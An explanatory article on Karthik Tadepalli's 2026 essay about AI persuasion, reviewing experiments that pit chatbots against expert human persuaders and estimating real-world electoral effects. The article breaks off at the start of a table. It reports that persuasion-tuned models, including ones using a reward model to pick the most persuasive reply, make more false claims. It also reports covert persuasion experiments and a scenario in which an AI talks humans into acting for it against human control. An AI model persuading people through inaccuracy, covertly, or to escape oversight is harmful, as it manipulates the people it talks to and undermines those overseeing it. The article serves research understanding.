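# "Where is all the AI persuasion?": Karthik Tadepalli's essay and the evidence for and against it

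## The essay, its author and its argument

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Researchers have run experiments on it for several years, and by 2026 they were finding that the best models changed people's minds more than skilled humans could. On 17 November 2026, two weeks after the US midterm elections, the economist Karthik Tadepalli published an essay about those findings, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, on his blog, Beyond Imitation. Tadepalli (2026) asks why systems that beat expert persuaders in studies seem to have moved so few people in elections and on social media. He answers that persuasion in a study does not translate into persuasion in the real world. The next day the essay also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the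 discussion of AI risk.

Tadepalli is a research scholar at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies the governance of AI. He works on the economic effects of transformative AI and is interested in designing economic evaluations for AI models. He has a PhD in economics from UC Berkeley. In *Six takes on AI and global development* (2026), he writes that he was a development economist before he "pivoted into AI safety", and his profile at the Roots of Progress Institute also lists the economics of science and technology. He therefore comes to political persuasion from a neighbouring field, but his background suits the question because development economists have long experience of programmes that do well in a small trial and then disappoint when a government rolls them out.

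### The worry

Persuasive AI is one of the older scenarios in writing about AI risk, and Tadepalli opens with two versions of it. In the political version, AIs talk people into believing or doing things they otherwise wouldn't, which harms elections and democratic institutions. In the more dramatic version, humans could lose control of AI because a system that cannot yet act in the world on its own convinces people to act for it. An earlier forum post, *Risks from AI persuasion*, argued for treating persuasive AI as somewhat distinct from the standard scenario of a misaligned system that seeks power. Its author was only moderately confident, and unsure whether persuasion is a separate threat, one example of how hard alignment is, or just a factor in how the world might change over a decade or two.

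Tadepalli reproduces two social media posts to show that the worry about AI persuasion reaches the top of the industry. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes". Lee (2023) reported the remark for Fox News about a week later, in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote that many people were going to get "one-shotted", gaming slang for killed by a single hit, by super persuasive superintelligences, and that he might be one of them. Musk did not define the word or give an example of anyone it had happened to, according to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026), and he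 did not explicitly say that the intelligences were AI. IBTimes UK mentioned the lack of evidence in the headline of *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026).

Neither post is evidence about what AI can do, and Tadepalli doesn't use them that way. Altman predicted that persuasion would come before general ability, and a reader who takes the 2026 experiments at face value might say the persuasion has already arrived. Musk was writing about systems more capable than any in use today, so a quiet midterm election is weak evidence for or against his fear.

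Altman has since raised a third concern, that AI could persuade people by accident. The summary of his October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, lists among its topics why this worries him more than an intentional takeover. Accidental persuasion would have no campaign behind it and no obvious beneficiary, so it would be hard to find with Tadepalli's approach of looking at who ran the messaging and whether they won.

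### What counts as persuasion, and how researchers measure it

Writers on the subject use "persuasion" in both a narrow and a broad sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation skips that process by deceiving them. Jones and Bergen, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), prefer to use persuasion for both, partly for practical reasons. People or AI systems told to change somebody's opinion are likely to mix rational and manipulative strategies, and a survey that records only the change in opinion can't separate them.

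The broad sense of persuasion suits the evidence better, because an experiment can find a large persuasive effect without showing how much of it came from honest argument. In this sense, persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

The effect itself is a difference between two groups. Researchers recruit participants and assign them at random either to a conversation with the persuader or to a control group, which often has a conversation of the same kind on an unrelated topic (an active control). Afterwards everyone rates, say, their support for a policy from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is

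$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}},$$

where each $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average rating. If the people who talked to the AI finish at 54 and the control group finishes at 50, the effect is 4 points. The control group is there because opinions drift anyway, with the news or simply because someone has asked about them, and random assignment makes it likely that both groups drift alike.

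*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment that illustrates the usual size of the effect. Researchers assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

The 3.9 points are an average shift in attitude on a 0–100 scale, not the percentage of Trump voters who changed sides. Someone whose preference for Harris rises from 20 to 24 has moved four points and will almost certainly still vote for Trump. The same average could also come from everyone shifting a little, or from a tenth of the participants shifting by 39 points while the rest stayed put, and those two groups would vote quite differently.

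Comparisons between persuaders are similarly easy to misread. Tadepalli reports that AIs in a June 2026 study moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. Those 5 points are the difference between the AIs' effect and the humans' effect, not the AIs' effect relative to a control group.

All of these figures describe people who had the conversation. In ordinary life, most of a persuader's intended audience never does. The share who read the message or enter the conversation is the persuader's reach. Reach is nearly complete in studies that recruit participants, because those people have agreed in advance to take part. A field experiment is a randomised trial on people going about their ordinary lives. It keeps the control group but lets people ignore the message, so it is the most direct way to test whether a laboratory effect also occurs outside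 the laboratory.

### The argument in five steps

With those terms in hand, Tadepalli's reasoning goes as follows.

1. In experiments, frontier models (the most capable ones available) change people's views in live conversation more than expert human persuaders do.
2. Every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world can get hold of this technology. If the advantage held outside experiments, we should expect to see it working.
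3. Elections and social media show no sign of it.
4. The experiments are therefore misleading about real-world impact.
5. Persuasion is a rare hard-to-evaluate task on which we can check test results against real events, so the gap helps to predict whether AI progress will extend to other tasks that are hard to evaluate.

The essay's experimental premise has the firmest support. Its main source, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments in which AI systems reliably beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. The team came largely from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Tadepalli compares the result with older studies, in which AIs were on average about as persuasive as humans, and sees a steady rise in AI persuasiveness. The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the work under the heading "Superpersuasion"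 and quoted the researchers' conclusion that the open questions are now how, where and on whose behalf people will exercise this capability, and Tadepalli's essay addresses the question of where.

The expectation of visible results is much less secure because it depends on several assumptions. Campaigns and agencies must have used conversational AI for persuasion, and used it competently. Enough of their audience must have paid attention. The resulting change must also have been large enough to stand out from everything else that moves votes, such as the economy and the candidates. Tadepalli says a visible result in an election would be a late swing toward whichever side was doing the AI messaging, which the polls would partly miss. That is a fair test for a large effect, but a small one, confined to the few voters who replied to a chatbot, could be real and still be undetectable in the vote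 totals.

Tadepalli also states his finding at two strengths. In the introduction, he asks whether persuasion in a study setting translates into real-world persuasion, and answers "no". In the heading over his evidence, he claims only that "there's no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild", which is compatible with persuasion that nobody has measured.

The weaker wording fits his evidence better. He draws on election results and polling errors, campaigns' own accounts of what worked, OpenAI's reports on foreign influence operations (coordinated and usually covert attempts to shape opinion) and his own impression of bot accounts on Twitter. None of this evidence has a control group. The essay's main comparison is therefore between randomised measurements and uncontrolled observations, and the observations can rule out big effects with far more confidence than small ones.

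"Misleading" here refers to the conditions of the studies, which Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up and give the AI their attention, whereas a canvasser at the door has to win it first. In the essay's subtitle, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen", he puts most of the blame on reach. On this reading, the experimenters measured a real effect of conversations, but it is a mistake to expect the same average effect across a population that mostly isn't having them.

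### Scope, and two earlier versions of the claim

Tadepalli limits the essay to political and social media persuasion, and specifically to what the studies measure, "directly communicating information and opinions". He excludes, for example, an AI that controls a platform and could shape opinion by manipulating its recommendations rather than by arguing with people. The restriction makes sense for testing the experiments, because success or failure by other means wouldn't be evidence for or against them.

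Because the essay focuses on mass politics, its conclusion covers less than the worry it opens with. An AI that persuaded a single engineer or official to act on its behalf would not appear in election results or counts of fake accounts. Evidence about mass politics can weaken the case for fearing persuasion of electorates without much affecting the case for the scenario about human control. The essay's scope also excludes commercial persuasion and fraud, although they too can work by direct communication.

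Others had noticed the same gap that autumn. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, wrote on 1 September that AI systems can persuade people but that turning this into meaningful influence may be harder. Five weeks later the research organisation Forethought published *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, in which Linch (2026) judged that they "(probably)" do not do so in the world. This is nearly Tadepalli's thesis, with a hedge. Linch also thought it surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive current systems are, and that people understand this substantially less well than they understand AI's abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

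Linch uses a much wider definition, which includes mass persuasion, relationship-building, deception and the hijacking of attention, as well as changing someone's mind in dialogue. The choice of definition affects how persuasive an AI counts as being. An AI that wins every argument with a captive audience but can't attract its own audience is only partly good at persuading if getting noticed is part of persuasion. It is superb at persuading, and lacks a separate skill, if persuasion covers only what happens once the conversation has begun.

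Linch also sets a higher standard than Tadepalli for calling persuasion "superhuman". Tadepalli uses the word, with the qualifier "on paper", for models that beat the best persuaders the experimenters could find. Linch puts superhuman persuasion a tier above peak human ability, and the examples of peak ability include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion and Henry Kissinger in diplomacy. By that standard, beating champion debaters in text chat is impressive but not enough by itself to count as superhuman.

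### Checkable and fuzzy tasks

Tadepalli ends his argument with a reason to care about the gap beyond persuasion. A checkable task is one whose result is easy to mark right or wrong, such as a mathematical proof or a program that comes with tests. He calls a task fuzzy when its quality is hard to evaluate. Persuading voters is fuzzy, and so is much of AI research, where there is no list of correct answers for what to work on. He calls it "the critical question today" whether progress on checkable tasks will generalise to fuzzy ones. Evidence on this is scarce because fuzzy tasks are hard to evaluate.

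Persuasion appeals to Tadepalli as a test case because AI does extremely well at it in controlled studies, and the same skill ought to matter in elections and online campaigns. But whether the case tells us anything about research depends on why so little AI persuasion seems to happen outside those studies. If a model can't work out how to win a distracted voter's attention, it lacks an ability, and it might well have a similar weakness in research. If voters are ignoring text messages from strangers, whoever or whatever wrote them, it is much harder to draw a lesson about research.

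## What controlled experiments have found

Tadepalli supports his claim that AIs are superhuman persuaders "on paper" with three works: the 2026 contest between AIs and expert humans, a study of voters before elections in three countries, and a meta-analysis of older experiments. His summary of the effect sizes mostly matches the papers. He leaves out two findings that matter for an argument about elections. The effects fade within months, and the conversations that change people's opinions most aren't necessarily the ones that get them to act.

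### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could beat people who persuade professionally or competitively. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on policy, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten stances on British politics, for example that the UK should keep the monarchy, raise the state pension age or return historic objects to other countries. Software then matched the participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as an active control, an AI that chatted about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards the participant rated the stance again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

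The essay's figure of "nearly 20,000 conversations on policy issues" is a little too high, though this doesn't affect its argument. The three policy experiments account for 16,088 conversations, and the figure also includes 2,890 from a fourth experiment on giving to charity.

The researchers estimated the effects with a regression of the form

$$\text{post} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{pre} + \gamma_{\text{issue}} + \delta_{\text{group}} + \theta\,\text{attempt} + u_{\text{persuader}} + v_{\text{persuadee}} + \varepsilon,$$

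where "pre" and "post" are a participant's ratings on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, and "attempt" counts the conversations that participant had already had. The number of interest is $\delta_{\text{group}}$, the difference between one type of persuader and the control. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for some persuaders being better than others and some participants being easier to move. Without them, one gifted debater's twenty conversations would count as twenty independent pieces of evidence about debaters.

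Earlier comparisons had mostly used crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Hackenburg and colleagues began with 132 crowd workers, then recruited stronger opponents. They held a three-week elimination tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited the best to return. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy stances and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The researchers also hired canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The best performers in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000.

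| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | The tournament, and four days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

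The AIs moved people by about 13 points. The humans were all persuasive too, but less so. World-class debaters who had prepared beat random crowd workers who hadn't by 3.6 points, and the AIs beat the debaters by more than that.

The coaching result comes from a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned for another try. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that someone could check. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have done nothing at all. (When the researchers compare each group only with the AIs in its own experiment, the lead shrinks from 6.0 points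 before coaching to 4.1 after it. The 4.6 in the table pools the AIs' results across experiments.)

Tadepalli describes the canvassers as "expert political canvassers", which isn't quite right. They were charity fundraisers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, though the researchers also call them political canvassers at one point. Asking for a donation is a different job from changing someone's view of the pension age, and on policy the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, so their defeat is weaker evidence about political professionals than the essay implies.

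No individual human seems to have been as persuasive as the AIs were on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human in the first two experiments, 318 estimates in all. The highest was 9.9 points, from a coached debater, while the AIs averaged 13.9 points in those experiments. The AIs led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Their lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the stance, though people who already agreed had less room to move.

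The main limitation is that all the conversations were typed and between strangers. Canvassers are mostly used to talking aloud, where tone and rapport may matter more, and a friend or local councillor starts with trust that a stranger lacks. In the November 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers limited their conclusion to text-based conversation with the experts they tested. That is narrower than Tadepalli's conclusion that the best AIs "now out-persuade the best humans we can find".

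### The throughput test

The AIs had much higher throughput, meaning they produced more text in a given time. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds, while the AIs' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI limited to roughly the debaters' pace, with about 51 words a reply and a delay of about 92 seconds, to find out how much of the AIs' lead depended on throughput.

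Imposing the delay was simple, but the models didn't reliably keep to a word limit. Some overshot and others undershot. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters'. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ the model's average up to day $t$, and $p_t$ the share of the conversations collected by then, the new target is

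$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

If the debaters average 54 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its target for the remaining 60% is (54 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 50 words.

When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limited AI might still be a point better or worse than the debaters, but the interval excludes a lead as large as the original. Without these limits, the same models beat their limited versions by 4.2 points.

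The researchers think the extra text works by carrying more information. Unconstrained AIs made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and handicapped ones about 12. Participants rated the handicapped AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how much they felt understood and enjoyed the conversation. They also found the handicapped AI more human. Across types of persuader, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. (On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 claims to 10 helps about as much as going from 20 to 40.) When the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the difference between human and AI persuaders was no longer significant.

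This is good evidence that throughput matters and weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason. The researchers didn't randomise the number of claims, which rises with almost anything that makes a message longer. If 1.6 extra claims amounted to a 54% increase, the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The handicapped AI made about twelve and did no better. The humans were therefore more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their claims better or put them more naturally. Because the handicap changed length and delay together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

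The chat interface also made the humans slower than they might be elsewhere. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign volunteer could paste in prepared paragraphs. Much of what people read on social media is closer in length to the handicapped AI's replies than to the free-running AI's, so the AI may lose a large part of its measured advantage there.

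### What makes a model persuasive

Several of the same researchers had already found that information was important to persuasion. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the person.

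They also tested whether a conversation persuades more than a written message. A 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. The written messages had a sizeable effect on their own, and conversations had about 50% more.

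Post-training, in which developers shape a model's behavior after it has learned from a large amount of text, produced the biggest gains, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most successful of the researchers' own methods trained a second model, called a reward model, on about 56,000 past conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for the open-source Llama models, and made a version small enough to run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial frontier models. Training a model to imitate the most successful conversations had almost no effect on its persuasiveness.

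Instructions had the next largest effect. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points of models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques well regarded by psychologists and campaigners did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common public worry since the Cambridge Analytica affair, added only about 0.4 points. Larger models did modestly better. Ten times as much computing power in training went with 1.6 more points, less than half the 3.5-point difference between two releases of GPT-4o that seem to have differed only in post-training.

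The more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. Across the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were more true than false, according to an automated checker that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But instructions to use information lowered the accurate share of the newer GPT-4o's claims from 78% to 62%, and the GPT-4o release that gained 3.5 points in persuasion lost 12.5 points in accuracy. The false claims don't appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to keep producing facts runs short of good ones. In the contest with the experts, some models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate.

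These results also suggest that the contest didn't show AI at its most persuasive. Its models had the information-first instructions but no training in persuasion. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the best model, instructions, training and personalisation would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of that system's claims would be inaccurate. Linch also suspects that laboratory studies don't get the most out of the models, partly for ethical reasons, since researchers, unlike propagandists, can't have a chatbot lie about who it is to win an argument.

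### Voters in three elections

Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots can change people's opinions of election candidates, not just of museum objects. *Nature* published their paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, at the same time as the *Science* paper. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), they randomly assigned voters to a text conversation with a chatbot that promoted one side or the other, and measured the change in the voters' opinions and voting intentions. They ran the experiment before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

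The American experiment, two months before polling day, involved more than 2,300 people and produced the shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters, which is small by the standards of these papers. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2025), a Cornell University press release on the *Nature* and *Science* results, the chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. A plausible explanation is that by the autumn of 2024 few Americans had much left to learn about Donald Trump. If so, chatbots have the least new information to offer in the elections that people worry about most, and would sway voters more easily on a little-known candidate or an obscure ballot question.

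Unlike the participants in the contest with the experts, these voters knew that an AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. A warning should make people more wary, but the voters had also agreed to hear the chatbot out.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people again found chatbots that gave them facts more persuasive than those that took other approaches, such as telling good stories, but that the fact-heavy chatbots were also prone to falsehood. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the commentary that accompanied the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai saw a risk of chatbots "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because a model may have more accurate information supporting one side.

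Tadepalli notes that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political ads. This compares several minutes of conversation with an ad, per person reached, so it doesn't show which would move more votes for the same money.

### The older comparisons with humans

For the earlier research, the essay relies on Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. Hölbling and the others searched for experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders, up to May 2025, and found seven that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each result into Hedges' $g$:

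$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{X}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{X}_{\text{human}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of individual outcomes around those averages, and $J$ is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. A positive $g$ favours the AI.

The combined estimate was a $g$ of 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If individual ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a negligible half-point advantage for the AI. By the same conversion, the AIs' 8.2-point lead over random laypeople in 2026 would be a $g$ of about 0.33, so something clearly changed between the two results.

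Tadepalli thinks newer studies find AIs ahead mostly because models got better and started holding conversations. He writes that results varied widely between the seven studies, and that the model, the format (conversation or one-off message) and the topic explained most of the variation. Hölbling and colleagues also found wide variation but are much less sure what explains it. When they tested the model, the format and the topic one at a time, none made a statistically significant difference. Only a regression with all three together explained most of the variation (82%), and it fitted six coefficients to twelve data points. They warn that it may be overfitted, meaning that it fits the quirks of these studies and would fail on new ones. With so little data, a single misclassified estimate could affect the result, and they count seven one-off-message estimates in one part of the paper and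 eight in another.

Even taken at face value, the combined regression supports only half of the essay's explanation. Conversations were more persuasive than one-off messages, as Tadepalli says, but newer models were not more persuasive than older ones. The GPT-3 family came out more persuasive than GPT-4, and the Claude 3 models came out less persuasive than GPT-4. These differences are probably noise, in which case the regression is not evidence that newer models are more persuasive.

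The *Science* paper is a better guide to what changed. In it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, not far short of the 13 or so points that AIs achieved against the experts a year later. The comparison is rough because the issues and conversations differed, but much of the ability seems to have been present by early 2025. Researchers seem to have found it when they let models talk at length, told them to use facts, and tested them against humans under the same conditions. The "clear trajectory" the essay describes may partly reflect changes in how people run the experiments.

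### Opinions and actions

Campaigns ultimately want votes, money or signatures, but most persuasion studies measure only opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

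The conversations took about seven minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, they raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, or about 13 more signatures for every 100 participants, and by 19.7 points in the second.

The researchers then tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but both are estimated from very few points. By a standard approximation, the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to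 detect. On this evidence alone, a fairly strong link between opinions and actions remains possible.

The results for information are more convincing. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue had the largest effect of any strategy on opinions but the smallest on signatures, 16.2 points. Other strategies included appealing to emotion, asking for small commitments first, and helping people plan when and how they would act. An AI free to combine all the strategies had the largest effect on signatures, 23.7 points. The more people thought they had learned from a version of the AI, the more it had changed their opinions, but perceived learning didn't predict signing. So the fact-heavy style that gives AI its lead in arguments may not be the best for getting people to act.

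The two effects also seem to occur in different people. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. A party could gain votes by using AI to get its own supporters to the polls without changing anyone's mind, and the opinion studies would be a poor guide to how well that would work.

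The last part of the contest with the experts also tested behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, which is a different kind of information from facts about an issue. The AI raised the average donation by about 17p compared with the control, and the canvassers raised it by about 6p. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

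The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could be anything from zero to 13p, but the difference of 11p is well established (the interval runs from 6p to 15p). Linch thinks the researchers considerably overstate this result, since decisions about fractions of a pound may not tell us much about real donations. This criticism seems fair, because giving away part of a bonus that arrived minutes ago is easier than agreeing to a monthly direct debit. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and no experiment described here has observed actual votes.

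### How long the effects last

Most of these figures come from questions people answered immediately after the conversation. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The effects in the *Nature* study were also weaker but still evident after a month, according to Science News.

The longest follow-up is in the November revision of the paper comparing AIs with experts. In September 2026, about five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to answer the questions again. The AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The humans' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 to divide, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect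 on what they gave. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't, but the result fits the one-month figures reasonably well.

Beliefs about conspiracies may be an exception. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Perhaps a specific factual belief stays corrected once someone has addressed the reasons for it, whereas people hear new arguments about immigration or pensions every week. The experiment didn't compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is better than people at producing lasting change.

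If the effect of persuasion fades as quickly for opinions about candidates as for opinions about policy, a voter who talks to a chatbot in early September will have lost more than half of the effect by November. A campaign would have to reach people in the last few weeks or keep talking to them. Continued persuasion may not work, at least when it is covert. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes about a tenth as far as one open conversation.

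## How large an effect to expect outside experiments

To turn an effect per conversation into an effect on a whole electorate, follow a group of voters from the first message to polling day and multiply by the share left at each stage:

$$\text{votes gained} = N \times r \times s \times e \times d \times (1 - c).$$

Here $N$ is the number of voters the campaign contacts, $r$ is the share who reply, and $s$ is the share of repliers who stay for a proper conversation, so reach is $r \times s$. The conversation changes the votes of a share $e$ of those who stay. A share $d$ of those changes lasts until polling day, and the other side's persuasion cancels a share $c$ of what remains.

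Tadepalli supplies two of these numbers. He cites a midterm campaign, covered in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, whose chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would get replies from about 17,000, of whom 1,700 to 3,400 would stay for an hour or more.

The experiments mostly measured attitudes and never votes, so $e$ has to be assumed. If one long conversation in twenty changes a vote, the campaign gains 85 to 170 votes, at most 0.017% of the people it texted. This assumes that the texts go out just before the election, so the effect doesn't fade, and that the other side does nothing. If all the voters gained came from the opponent, the margin would move by twice as much, up to 340 votes. That could decide a very close race, but it would be too small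 to detect in the results.

Even if the chatbot changed the vote of everybody who stayed, a million texts would gain only 1,700 to 3,400 votes.

### How many people will talk to a campaign's chatbot

The 1.7% doesn't look unusually low. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided, on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group counted more than 1.1 million people who received the texts and just over 10,000 who answered, or about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, but there was no control group to show whether the chatbot contributed.

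NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports a higher figure. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. The same partner said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements can be true if the firm sent each person between four and twelve texts. The response rate can therefore differ by a factor of ten depending on whether it is calculated per person or per text, and vendors have an obvious reason to use the per-person rate because it is higher.

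These rates are weak evidence of how good the AI is. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when the voter answers. A low reply rate therefore mostly reflects how people treat texts from political campaigns.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on willingness to talk, from a small recruitment trial. In February 2025, the researchers, then at Yale, spent $199.74 on ads on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat with an AI. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and 650 people clicked, but only 55, or 0.4% of the accounts reached, typed anything to the chatbot.

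In March they tried again, offering $1 for a conversation. The ad reached 8,253 people, and 248 started the survey that contained the chatbot. The chatbot opened by asking what they thought about in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, and 59% never answered. The other 102 wrote at least one message, but only 73 wrote two or more, which is 0.9% of the people who saw the ad. 168 people left an email address to collect their dollar, so at least 66 of them never wrote to the chatbot.

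This trial had no control group and didn't measure anyone's opinions, so it shows only how many people would start talking. That number is probably higher than a real campaign would get, because people tend to respond better to a university than to other organisations that ask for their time.

Paid laboratory participants behave differently. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people leave after two turns, but they stayed for seven on average. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, predicted in The Spokesman-Review that outside the laboratory it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

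### Which assumption matters most

The formula is a product, so doubling any one of $r$, $s$ or $e$ doubles the result. The assumptions differ in how uncertain they are and how much they could increase. The table starts from the worked example with 15% of repliers staying, which gives about 128 votes per million people texted, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Votes per million |
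|---|---|---|---|
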